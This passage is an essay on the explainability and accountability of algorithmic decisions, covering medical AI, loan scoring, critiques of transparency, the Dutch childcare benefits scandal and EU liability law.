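Much medical evidence comes as scans, notes and conversations, so using an interpretable model may sacrifice more accuracy in medicine than in lending. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine shouldn't make this sacrifice as a general rule. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also done great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a lethal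 prejudice, and would rather rely on careful testing than on explanations where knowledge of causes is this patchy.

One reply concerns a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could go home, some patients with asthma might have died as a result. Yet the prediction would have counted as correct in a test on the same records. London answers that the model was right about who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question. This is true, but somebody has to notice that the question has changed, and one way to do so is to see that asthma lowers the risk score.

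Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, make a more practical objection. Doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, and an accurate system won't help patients if their doctors ignore it. This gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems.

A recent result tests London's argument. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study, published in *Science*, in which Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

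*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had already reported that the system scored up to 85% on the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that the 21 physicians in that test had no access to textbooks or colleagues. The physicians in the 2026 study did have reference materials, so that objection is now somewhat weaker.

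On the hard cases, the gap is 47 more correct diagnoses in every hundred. If it carried over to real patients, a hospital that refused to use the system until someone could explain its workings would miss many correct diagnoses. London's argument is most persuasive here. But London also wants prospective trials that measure patient outcomes, and approval only for the tasks researchers have tested, so results from simulated cases aren't enough.

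Zerilli and colleagues would draw a different conclusion from the same figures. They hold AI and people to the same standard, but say stricter rules for machines would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. The study supports only the accuracy condition. Even if both conditions were met, the stricter rules wouldn't necessarily require fuller explanations, because Zerilli and colleagues know of nobody who argues that algorithms could be more transparent than people.

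### What a patient would still need to know

Suppose an AI system diagnoses a rare disease and the treatment has serious side effects. The patient doesn't need to know how the network calculated the diagnosis. People taking aspirin likewise needed to know what it was for and what harm it might do, but not how it relieved pain.

This patient would need to know that an AI system suggested the diagnosis, how often the system is wrong, and which symptoms and test results fit the diagnosis and which don't. A system that is right in 83% of hard cases is wrong in about one in six, so the patient should ask whether another test could confirm the result before treatment begins. A doctor could answer most of this from the medical record without examining how the system works internally.

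An algorithm's average performance can also be misleading. Robbins notes that the mole-checking algorithm performs worse on dark skin, so a patient with dark skin needs to know how well it works on dark skin.

The hardest case is when the doctor disagrees with the system. A doctor who gets a third of such cases right has good reason to defer to a system that gets five-sixths of them right, but a doctor who always defers will catch none of its mistakes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together and help doctors justify their decisions. If so, explanations may be worth having in medicine for London's own reason, that more patients get the right diagnosis.

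London's argument doesn't apply easily to the loan. Another test, or time, will often show whether a diagnosis was right. The lender never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid, so it can't check its refusals that way. A doctor and patient also usually want the same thing from a diagnosis, whereas a lender may profit from a rule that treats some applicants badly.

### Where the positions agree and differ

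Nobody in this debate wants reasons for a move in a board game, and few would ask for them when a bank checks a suspicious payment. But Robbins, Rudin, Vredenburgh, and Zerilli and colleagues all think that decisions as serious as criminal sentences and the withdrawal of welfare benefits call for reasons, or at least for a model that people can check. Vredenburgh would ban opaque procedures for these decisions if they left people unable to learn how to comply with the rules.

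Most of them would also expect reasons for a refused loan, but they disagree about what the lender should do if its model is too complex to explain. Robbins would have the lender write its rules by hand, and Rudin would have it train an interpretable model. Zerilli and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate of the weights. Vredenburgh would tolerate a rougher explanation if credit is a benefit rather than an entitlement. Karlan and Kugelberg doubt that people have a general right to an explanation of particular decisions.

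They disagree more sharply about diagnosis, because requiring an explanation can lead to deaths if it keeps a more accurate system out of use. Hiring is also unsettled, because a single rejection usually matters less than a prison sentence. Vredenburgh leaves open how many hiring decisions require an explanation. Kyle Behm's rejections became serious because one employer after another used a personality test, and no single employer could have seen this pattern from its own decision.

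## Why seeing inside a system may not make it accountable

Kyle Behm could challenge his rejections because his father, a lawyer, knew how to act on the news that his son had scored "red". An accountable organisation has to answer for its decisions to someone who can question it and impose consequences, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. A lender could publish all its code and still not be accountable to anyone. Many calls for transparency overlook this and assume that once people can see how a system works, somebody will hold its owner accountable.

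### Ten ways transparency can fail

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) is the best-known critique of this assumption. It describes the ideal of transparency as the reasoning that observing a system produces knowledge about it, and that this knowledge lets people control it. It traces the ideal to the 18th century, when Sweden gave publishers access to government records and Jeremy Bentham wrote that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". Some early versions were oppressive, such as New York's "lantern laws", which made enslaved people carry lamps after dark unless a white person was with them.

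Ananny and Crawford name ten limits to transparency. The most important is probably that it may not give anyone the power to change what it reveals. Some organisations can tolerate the shame that campaigners expect will make them change. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness. A lender could keep using a published formula that caused outrage if nobody had the authority to stop it.

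Transparency can also do harm. The people who helped enslaved Americans escape on the Underground Railroad depended on secrecy, and a lender that published the loan records behind its formula might reveal borrowers' debts to their neighbours. An organisation can also use openness to hide things, for example by answering a request for its records with all of them, printed on hundreds of reams of paper, so that nobody can easily find the incriminating page.

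Transparency can be partial, though debates about it often present only total secrecy and total openness as options. WikiLeaks released an entire database of military logs from Afghanistan, redacting parts only when its media partners insisted. Edward Snowden instead let journalists he trusted decide which surveillance documents the public needed to see. A lender could likewise show a regulator everything and an applicant only their own calculation.

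Openness burdens individuals with finding the information, interpreting it and acting on it. Someone choosing between lenders would have to compare their formulas, which works only if every lender publishes one that people can understand. Openness also doesn't necessarily produce trust, and little good research shows that it does. Distrust can also be a reason for secrecy. Leonardo da Vinci kept the details of his submarine designs to himself because he feared that people would use them to commit murder at sea.

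Professionals restrict what outsiders can see to protect their expertise, and companies can use public information to protect their interests. Tobacco companies, for example, used public research to keep offering alternative explanations for the harm their products did. People may also see a system without understanding it. Friedrich Froebel, who founded the kindergarten, gave children objects to combine so they could discover how patterns arise. Similarly, an applicant who could change the numbers in an online copy of the loan formula might learn more than one who only read it.

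Some limits are technical. Google's photo app once labelled Black people as gorillas, and engineers with complete access to the system couldn't say precisely where the fault lay. A program could also estimate an applicant's race, use the result and immediately delete it, leaving nothing for anyone to request under a freedom of information law. Systems also change, so code and data published in January won't explain a refusal in June if the lender has retrained its model in between.

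Apart from the technical limits and the speed of change, nearly every problem on this list would also apply to a bank that gave its loan officers a paper rulebook, so better software can't fix most of them.

### Looking across instead of inside

Ananny and Crawford propose looking "across" a system instead of inside it, by examining the people, institutions, data and code that together produce a decision. For the loan, these would include the company that supplied the credit file, the staff who logged late payments, the manager who chose the pass mark of 60, the complaints team and the regulator. Suppose again that the late payment belongs to someone else with the same name. To find this mistake, someone would have to ask how the entry got into the file, because the formula is working as intended and inspecting it would not reveal the error.

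Each of the ten limits then becomes a question about the arrangement. If exposure can't shame an organisation, who has power over it? If a system depends on individuals to watch it, do they have the motivation, skills and allies they need? If a system's own builders can't explain its failures, should anyone use it, or should it have been built at all?

These are good questions, but the article doesn't specify who should answer them or what should follow from a bad answer. It leaves implementation as the next step. An auditor could use it to decide where to look, but not what should count as a failure.

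*AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) describes algorithmic audits, in which researchers, campaigners or regulators analyse a system's results for bias, often without access to its code. An auditor could send the lender pairs of invented applications that differ only in how long the applicant has lived at the address, or compare refusal rates across thousands of real applications. Neither test would tell the applicant who had made the late payment recorded on the file.

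### Knowing as seeing

Larsson and Heintz reach a similar position through the metaphor that equates knowing with seeing. In everyday speech, we say that an argument is clear, that someone who knows nothing is in the dark, and that a system nobody understands is a black box. Because knowledge is good, transparency sounds good too, and is hard to argue against.

The word "transparency" is useful to companies as well as to their critics. Matthew Crain warns in his study of American data brokers, which Larsson and Heintz cite, that transparency can deflect regulation and create only "an illusion of reform". Aula and Erkkilä point out that citizens appeal to openness when they want to scrutinise a government decision, companies when they want open markets with less regulation, and developers when they want to build new products faster. These groups can all support transparency while wanting incompatible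 things.

Larsson and Heintz prefer the phrase "transparency in AI" to "algorithmic transparency". In computer science, an algorithm is a finite series of steps for solving a class of problem. But a 2019 report for the European Parliament on algorithmic transparency lists algorithms as only one of seven matters that need attention, alongside data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage.

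Programmers rarely write discrimination into code, so someone who reads only the code will probably miss it. A loan formula, for example, doesn't show whether staff recorded late payments consistently across borrowers, so the reader would also have to examine the old loan records. The term "AI" is imprecise, since by one count people have defined intelligence alone in at least 70 ways. But the choice of label seems less important than whether people remember to examine the records as well as the code.

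Larsson and Heintz would add six subjects to the technical field of explainable AI, including ownership, abuse and literacy. Ownership matters because a lender may treat its formula as a trade secret, and courts now weigh that claim against the applicant's rights. Abuse matters because an applicant who knows that the lender considers time at an address might lie about having moved. Literacy means whether applicants know enough about data and algorithms to understand what the lender tells them.

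They also include the words and symbols used to explain mathematics to ordinary people. If the lender calls 41 a "risk score", the applicant may think it measures something about them, whereas "41 points under our rules" makes it clearer that someone chose the rules. The trade in consumer data is on the list because it can put a stranger's late payment in the applicant's file. Personalised outcomes are the last addition, because each applicant sees only their own result, and a supervisory authority with limited access may not notice that the lender refuses one group more often.

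Larsson and Heintz conclude that transparency is a matter of balancing interests. This is sensible, but they leave out the hardest part, which is a rule for weighing a lender's trade secret against an applicant's wish to know.

*Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) divides transparency into explanation, mediation, literacy and legal trade-offs. Mediation is how information reaches people, through text, pictures or an interface, and it can fail even for experts. In a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, data scientists misused visual tools for interpreting models and trusted the tools too much. Mediation also fails with notices about data collection, such as cookie banners, which most consumers don't understand and many ignore.

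The chapter is also warier about literacy than the 2020 article. Larsson and colleagues accept that learning about AI can empower people, but warn that policies that rely on it may shift the work of scrutiny from companies and authorities to their users. This warning is close to Ananny and Crawford's worry about the burden on individuals, and it seems right. An applicant who took a course in statistics would understand the refusal better but still couldn't make the lender change its formula.

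### Publishing a formula and explaining a refusal

Most of this criticism concerns general disclosure, in which an organisation publishes its code, data or rules for anyone to inspect. An applicant who has been refused a loan wants an explanation of one decision, and several of the ten limits apply much less to that. A one-page letter is unlikely to overwhelm anyone. It contains the applicant's own data, so it needn't expose anyone else's. The lender can explain one refusal and keep its old loan records private, which avoids the false choice between secrecy and openness. Changes to the system over time also matter less, because the lender is explaining a past decision and only needs to have kept the records.

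The two kinds of disclosure differ less when the model is simple. The letter modelled on NIST's principles sets out the applicant's whole calculation, so anyone who assumes that each factor counts in proportion could work out the formula from it. A lender worried about its trade secrets would object to this letter almost as much as to publication. If the lender used a neural network, one letter would reveal very little about its decisions on other applicants.

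Other limits apply in full to a letter explaining a refusal, which is little use if the applicant can't follow it or if nobody at the lender has the power to correct a mistake. If the lender's engineers can't explain their neural network in general, they can't simply read off the reasons for one refusal either. A letter may even place a heavier burden on the individual than a published formula, which a single journalist can examine on behalf of every applicant. The person who receives a letter has to spot the problem and pursue it alone. What that person can do with the letter matters more than how much it contains, which is close to the test of usefulness that the legal scholar Miriam Buiten proposes.

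The organisation also has a lot of control over what it sends. In a study in Söderlund's (2025) doctoral thesis, *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, volunteers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden asked 26 insurers how automated systems set their home insurance premiums. Most replies were vague and incomplete. Danish companies tended to name more kinds of data and explain more clearly why they used them, while Polish and Dutch companies often cited business confidentiality. A few insurers replied late or not at all.

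The vague replies may have been legal, because it was unclear whether the duty to explain a decision's logic covered these premiums. But the study suggests that customers with a right to ask can still learn very little when the company decides what counts as an answer. Söderlund points out that the customers also couldn't check whether the information was accurate or complete.

### Information needs an audience

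Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people who are willing and able to examine it. Their main example is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. The developers made it open-source so that anyone could inspect it, but noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that openness had made people less inclined to contest the results.

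This evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on the developers' impressions and nobody ran a secret version of the Calculator for comparison. A model that decides who loses a benefit would probably attract more scrutiny than one that projects energy use. The worry is still plausible, because people can take the label "open-source" as assurance that a model is sound and not examine it themselves.

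People who are willing to scrutinise a system may still lack the ability. One developer of Pensim2, a British government model of pensioners' incomes, told Kolkman they had no idea how colleagues had derived some of its numbers. If people who work on a model every day don't fully understand it, outsiders will struggle. The US Congressional Budget Office, which once reviewed Pensim2, was well placed to do so because it used the same type of model. Kemper and Kolkman think that, for the same reason, it was unlikely to ask whether this was the right type of model.

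Speed is another obstacle. Organisations adopt models partly because they work faster than people, but a thorough review takes so long that the organisation may have replaced the model before it ends. In lending, this matters less to an applicant who was refused, because that decision still stands, than to a campaigner who wants to change how the lender treats future applicants.

### What explanation can hide

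In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) argue that transparency only has to make things visible. Someone else must then question the organisation and impose consequences. If nobody does, they argue, critics should not blame transparency. The remedy is stronger courts, parliaments and regulators, whose job would be harder with less visibility.

Busuioc and colleagues direct this argument partly at Ananny and Crawford, whom they quote as calling it "unnecessary and always insufficient" to look inside a system. The original phrase is "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient", and Ananny and Crawford accept in the same article that holding a system accountable may require access to its code. Busuioc and colleagues also think disclosure is insufficient on its own, so the two sides are closer than the quotation suggests.

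Busuioc and colleagues' more original complaint is that explanation has replaced disclosure. An organisation that explains something instead of handing over the original record can keep the record hidden and choose how to describe it. When the European Central Bank came under pressure to be more open, it resisted giving access to raw information and argued that transparency meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. Busuioc and colleagues see the same move in AI policy, where a company can keep its model secret and supply an explanation instead. Different explanation techniques may pick out different factors in the same decision, so the company can choose the one that suits it.

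A lender that wanted to avoid disputes about its credit files could send the applicant a letter saying that they hadn't lived at their address long enough. This would be true in a way, because 10 more years there would have raised the score from 41 to 61. But the letter would omit the late payment in the file, so the applicant would never find out that it was someone else's. If the lender had also published its formula, an adviser at a consumer group could see that late payments count and ask whether the file showed any.

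Most applicants won't study a formula, but journalists, researchers and campaign groups can study it for them and alert a regulator or parliament. Busuioc and colleagues call these outsiders "fire alarms". Secrecy makes their work much harder. Journalists and computer scientists have tried for years to reconstruct the COMPAS score, which predicts rearrest, but without the actual model they still can't settle whether it is biased.

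Companies often reply that publication would help people game the system. Busuioc and colleagues answer by citing Rudin, an advocate of interpretable models, who argues that gaming a well-designed system serves its purpose. Someone who pays their bills on time to improve their credit score, for example, has become a better borrower. Poor indicators, such as low water use as a sign of benefit fraud, are easier to exploit. This argument doesn't cover lying, however. An applicant who knew the formula could falsely claim to have lived at the same address for 13 years, so the lender would have to check.

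Busuioc and colleagues also sometimes make the contrast between disclosure and explanation sound sharper than it is. Even the raw data in a credit file reflect people's choices about what to record. And an applicant can't learn from a published formula what the lender believed about them in particular. Busuioc and colleagues would still allow explanations, but want to stop organisations from offering them instead of evidence. A lender could satisfy them by sending a clear letter and letting qualified outsiders check it against the formula and the file.

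### Regulators as the audience

Söderlund thinks the most important outsiders are public authorities. Individuals should still get information, but an authority can demand full access, compare many cases and impose penalties. It can also keep what it learns confidential, an arrangement that the legal scholar Frank Pasquale calls "qualified transparency". This deals with several of the ten limits, because competitors don't see the lender's trade secrets, borrowers keep their privacy, and applicants don't need to understand statistics.

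Giving an authority access to a system works only if the authority inspects it. Söderlund cites a European Parliament report in which 21 data protection authorities said that they lacked the staff, money or technical means to do their job effectively. The first draft of the European Union's AI Act projected between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff in each member state, which Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius called "dangerously optimistic". A government that wants to attract AI companies may also put pressure on the authority.

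Confidentiality also limits public scrutiny. Busuioc and colleagues, writing about the draft Act, objected that regulators would depend heavily on companies to report their own failures, and could share little of what the regulators learned with journalists, campaigners or parliaments. They added that people harmed by a system had no right to information about it. The final Act partly meets this objection by giving people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but it doesn't give the public a general view of the system.

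### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefit. As Busuioc and colleagues recount, the algorithm flagged people with a migration background disproportionately often. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, broke up or suffered lasting damage to their mental health, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. When victims tried to challenge the system, officials told them they couldn't access the algorithm's inputs. Some reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

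Parents needed an explanation of their own case to contest it. But an official who can't see the inputs can't write an honest explanation, so explaining these decisions depended on disclosure within the government. The problem extended beyond the tax authority. The Netherlands Court of Auditors found that ministries that had outsourced their algorithms knew little about them and referred questions about their quality to the supplier. Busuioc and colleagues therefore recommend that public authorities disclose how their systems work and buy only from suppliers who agree to give up secrecy.

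The case also supports Söderlund's emphasis on authorities with the power to investigate. The Dutch data protection authority reported in 2020 that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way, which no single family could have established from its own letter.

Disclosing how the algorithm worked would not have been enough, however. For years the tax authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small errors. The administrative courts upheld this in published rulings, so anyone could read about much of what ruined these families. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of some of the parents, but could only recommend that the tax authority compensate them. The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority in its 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht*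 ("Unprecedented injustice").

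## Who needs the explanation, and for what

The Dutch parents needed to know why officials had flagged their claims, while the data protection authority needed to know how the tax authority had used nationality across all claims. Buiten (2019) argues in *Towards Intelligent Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that, because needs differ in this way, lawmakers should ask who will use the information, what for, and whether anyone can produce it before deciding how much transparency the law should require.

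### Why "AI" is a poor target for a rule

A law requiring AI to be transparent would have to define AI. Buiten finds no definition precise enough for this and concludes that "AI is what we call AI". John McCarthy, who coined the term in 1956, defined it as the science of making intelligent machines, which is circular. Other definitions rely on autonomy. Most people would call a self-driving car autonomous and an ordinary car not, but a car that only automatically keeps its distance from the car ahead is hard to classify. Definitions based on intelligence go out of date. Chess programs, for example, counted as AI in the 1980s but impress few people now.

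Companies wouldn't know whether such a rule covered them until a court decided. The invented lender could argue that its formula isn't AI because a clerk can do the sum on paper, even though a learning program set the weights. The applicant would have the same complaint whether or not the formula counted as AI.

Buiten prefers to start with what these applications have in common, machine-learning algorithms, and ask how they go wrong. She isn't calling for a separate law of algorithms. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared internet law to a "law of the horse", which would lump together horse sales, horse kicks and veterinary care, all of which contract and tort law already cover. She concludes that existing fields of law may already contain the answer, provided lawyers understand what is new about the technology.

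The European Union (EU) defined AI anyway, in its AI Act of 2024, as machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. The European Commission then had to publish guidelines on what this definition includes, which lends some support to her point.

### Where errors get in

Errors can enter through the data, the testing or the decision model. The data may be a skewed sample, or may accurately reflect an unfair society. A hiring algorithm trained on data from a profession with few women may rate men as better candidates. More data won't necessarily help. Google Flu Trends had huge amounts of data and still greatly overestimated the prevalence of flu, partly because it missed seasonal patterns that ordinary statistical methods would have detected. In the lender's case, the flaw might be the uneven logging of late payments.

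Testing fails when the test cases don't resemble the people the system will be used on. If all the past borrowers were salaried employees, the lender could set aside some of their loans as a test, get excellent results, and still not know how well the formula works for the self-employed.

A decision model can also reconstruct information that its developers left out. Netflix reportedly showed some members promotional images that matched their race, though it had never asked them what their race was. Buiten warns that with enough data, it may be impossible to find and remove every variable that can stand in for a sensitive one. She accepts that some problems don't belong neatly to one source, but an investigator can still use the list to decide where to look, and two of the three sources are outside the formula.

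### Feasible for producers, useful to recipients

Buiten proposes that any transparency rule must be feasible, so that producers can comply, and useful, so that claimants, defendants and courts learn what they need. Ideally, an explanation would answer three questions, which she takes from Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues: what the main factors in the decision were, how changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases turned out differently.

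For the loan, the letter with the calculation already answers the first question. The corrected score of 56 answers the second, because it is still a refusal. Someone with the same income and late payment who differed only in having lived at their address for 13 years would score 61 and get the loan.

None of these answers explains to the applicant why time at an address should matter. Buiten points out that an algorithm's "motivation" is only a statistical correlation.

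A rule could require transparency about the inputs, the decision process or the outcomes. Inputs include the training and test data and an applicant's details. The decision process is how each input affects the result, which people can explain only if they can follow the model. Outcomes are the decisions, which outsiders can study in large numbers or test by changing one input at a time to see how the result changes. Buiten expects producers to find inputs and outcomes easier to disclose than the process, especially if a system keeps learning, because its source code then describes it only at one moment.

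With the toy formula, by contrast, the lender can print the decision process on one line, but releasing the old loan records would expose its borrowers' private information. What a lender can feasibly disclose therefore depends on the model, and a rule that always exempted the decision process would excuse lenders who could easily explain it.

Buiten would require more transparency when a decision greatly affects someone other than the decision-maker, and when there is reason to suspect an error. For a film recommendation, figures on the system's overall performance may be enough. Explanations take engineering time, may make the system somewhat less accurate, and are hardest for small companies to provide. But if no feasible explanation would be useful, she thinks lawmakers may have to consider limiting the system's use.

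### A negligence claim

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must normally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. Suppose again that the late payment belongs to someone else with the same name, and the applicant sues the lender over the flat they couldn't buy.

The court would first have to decide whether a lender owes applicants a duty to check that a credit file is theirs. Courts in many countries hesitate to find a duty of this kind when the loss is purely financial, and explaining the formula wouldn't change that. To decide whether the lender breached the duty, the court would need to know whether it matched files by name alone or also by date of birth, and whether other applicants had complained about mix-ups. That information is in the input data and the lender's procedures.

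The court needs the decision model to determine whether the error caused the refusal. This applicant's corrected score is 56, so the lender was careless but would have refused the loan anyway. Someone with the same income, 5 years at the address and no late payments should score 60. If a stranger's late payment ends up in that person's file, the score falls to 45 and the lender refuses the loan because of the mistake. Only the second applicant has a case on causation, but the outcomes alone can't show this because both applicants were refused after the same error.

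Real cases would often be more complicated. A credit agency may have mixed up the files, a software company may have written the matching program, and the lender may have relied on both. If the system only recommends a refusal and a loan officer makes the decision, Buiten expects causation to be even harder to prove. Courts may also have to ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, which is a difficult question when designers partly intend learning systems to do things nobody foresaw. She thinks injured people and judges will probably remain at a disadvantage against the producer's experts, even with a good explanation.

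She also wants everything the explanation must cover to be clear from the outset. But Reed (2018), in *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?*, argues that analysing a system's operations after the event is often possible and is sufficient for compensating victims. Reed thinks regulators should demand transparency in advance only where AI threatens fundamental rights or the public needs reassurance. This seems right for the loan, as long as the lender has kept the applicant's data and the version of the formula it used. The lender can then work out what a court needs without having prepared for a lawsuit over every refusal.

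### A discrimination claim

Suppose members of an ethnic minority have, on average, spent less time at their current address because many arrived in the country recently. The lender never asks about ethnic origin. Its inputs are income, years at the address and late payments, and a claimant who received only this list would see nothing wrong with it.

A list of inputs can also make a system seem more harmful than it is. If the lender collected postcodes, which may reveal ethnic origin, but gave them no weight, the postcodes would harm nobody. Buiten concludes that knowing the inputs is not enough to tell whether a system is harmful.

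With access to the model as well, the claimant could change an input, such as the applicant's years at the address, and see how the score moves. They couldn't test ethnic origin this way, because the formula has no field for it. The test proves that years at the address matter, but somebody would have to compare outcomes across groups to show that this factor hurts one group more than another.

Suppose the lender approves 60 of every 100 applicants from the majority and 30 of every 100 from the minority. In some American cases, such as employment cases, statistics like these can be enough to shift the burden of proof to the decision-maker. If a court treated the loan the same way, the lender would have to defend its rule, for example by showing that time at an address predicts repayment and that a less harmful factor wouldn't predict it as well. The claimant wouldn't have to explain how the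 formula produced the gap. Buiten considers this approach more workable than requiring details of how a sensitive trait affected one decision. I would add that it depends on someone having the statistics.

American support for this approach has weakened since she wrote. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintended discriminatory effects. Individuals can still sue under the employment statute, which an executive order can't repeal.

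Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers services offered to the public, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that it didn't discriminate. Those facts are hard to get. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice turned down without an interview, had no right to find out whether the company had hired someone else. But it also ruled that the national court could count the company's refusal to disclose any information among the facts suggesting discrimination. So if a lender tells an applicant nothing, a court may count that as evidence of discrimination.

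The lender may not have the statistics either, if it doesn't record applicants' ethnic origin. Someone would then have to survey applicants or estimate their origin from other data, and a regulator can organise that far more easily than one refused borrower can.

### The new Product Liability Directive

For physical harm, the EU has changed what a claimant must prove. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It treats all commercial software as a product, so nobody has to decide whether a program counts as AI. Manufacturers are liable without fault, so the claimant doesn't have to prove a duty of care or a breach of it. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective (less safe than people are entitled to expect),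 that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

A patient might end up in hospital after a dosing app recommends far too much insulin. If the patient presents enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also order something close to an explanation, by requiring the manufacturer to present the evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are reasonable.

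In the version that lawmakers approved, the recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which explain its purpose, add that the evidence may include new documents that the manufacturer compiles from what it already has. So a manufacturer can't necessarily satisfy the court by handing over millions of lines of code, which Buiten had rightly said would help nobody.

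If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective. It also presumes a defect if the app obviously malfunctioned, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a requirement to keep logs. Once a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

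If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its workings make the case hard to prove. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, and the best way to do so will often be to explain convincingly what the app did. This puts the work of explaining on the party that knows most about the system.

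The directive also addresses much of Buiten's worry about foreseeability. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence.

How this works in practice depends on national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Hungary adopted its law a year early. The Swedish and Finnish drafts dropped the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which may make the test easier to meet. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung*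 that, five days before the deadline, the Austrian government still hadn't put a bill to parliament.

The directive offers the refused loan applicant almost no help. It covers death, personal injury, damaged property and lost data. Financial loss and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves, so neither claim against the lender would fall under it.

### The AI Liability Directive that never came

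The Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims. It would have lowered the evidence requirements for claimants, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. It would also have made it easier to sue over discrimination by AI in recruitment (Silicon Republic, *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive*, 2025).

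In February 2025 the European Commission said it expected to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments. It formally withdrew the proposal that October in *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

The proposal wouldn't have helped the applicant whose corrected score is 56, because the lender could rebut a presumption of causation by recalculating the score. It might have helped the person with 5 years at the address, who has a good argument on causation but needs the formula to make it. Even then, national law would have had to allow damages for a purely financial loss.

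Members of the European Parliament called for the proposal's return in October 2026. Commissioner Jozef Síkela answered that national governments had been reluctant, and that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026: *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, objects that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split between Socialists and Greens, who want a new liability law, and the centre-right, which thinks Europe has enough regulation. Whatever the merits of more regulation in general, Benifei is right about the loan, because the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover this kind of loss and a fine paid to the state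 wouldn't help the applicant buy a flat.

### Questioning an algorithm afterwards

Buiten wanted an explanation's contents settled in advance, partly on the grounds that algorithms, unlike people, can't refine their explanations during a lawsuit without more training data. This was only partly true in 2019. Anyone with a loan-scoring formula and the applicant's data can change an input and see how the score would have changed, as often as they like, which isn't possible with a loan officer's decision. Buiten herself recommends this kind of testing in discrimination cases. But the algorithms she had in mind couldn't answer, in words, a question their developers hadn't planned for.

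Language models can answer an applicant's follow-up questions. If the lender connected one to its formula and the applicant's file, the applicant could ask whether removing the late payment would have helped, and then what would, without any retraining. A lawyer could check each answer against the formula's sum.

If, however, the language model made the decision itself, say by reading the application and replying "refuse", someone who asks it for reasons a month later gets a newly written explanation, which needs separate testing to establish whether it is true. Human witnesses invent reasons too, but they usually remember something of the day and can go to prison for lying. The language model may have only a saved transcript to work from, and its provider may have replaced the version that made the decision.

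A court would learn more from an expert who ran the original version of the model on the same application many times, with and without the late payment. If the model refused the loan 90 times in 100 with the late payment and 20 times in 100 without it, the late payment clearly mattered, whatever reasons the model gave. It's less clear that a court could order a manufacturer to run such a test under the Product Liability Directive. The recitals mention documents compiled from available evidence, and a new experiment arguably goes beyond that.

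Buiten's claim therefore needs updating, but her advice to prepare in advance still holds. The lender needs to keep the inputs, the instructions it gave the model and the exact model version, but it doesn't need to predict every question. Without those records, a court will get little more than a fluent answer.

### Five recipients

Buiten concentrates on courts and the people who appear before them, but most refused applicants never sue. They may only want to correct their file or learn how to qualify next year. A loan officer who can overrule the score needs to know when to distrust it, for instance when the applicant is self-employed and the past borrowers used to build the score weren't. The officer couldn't learn this from a list of the applicant's points.

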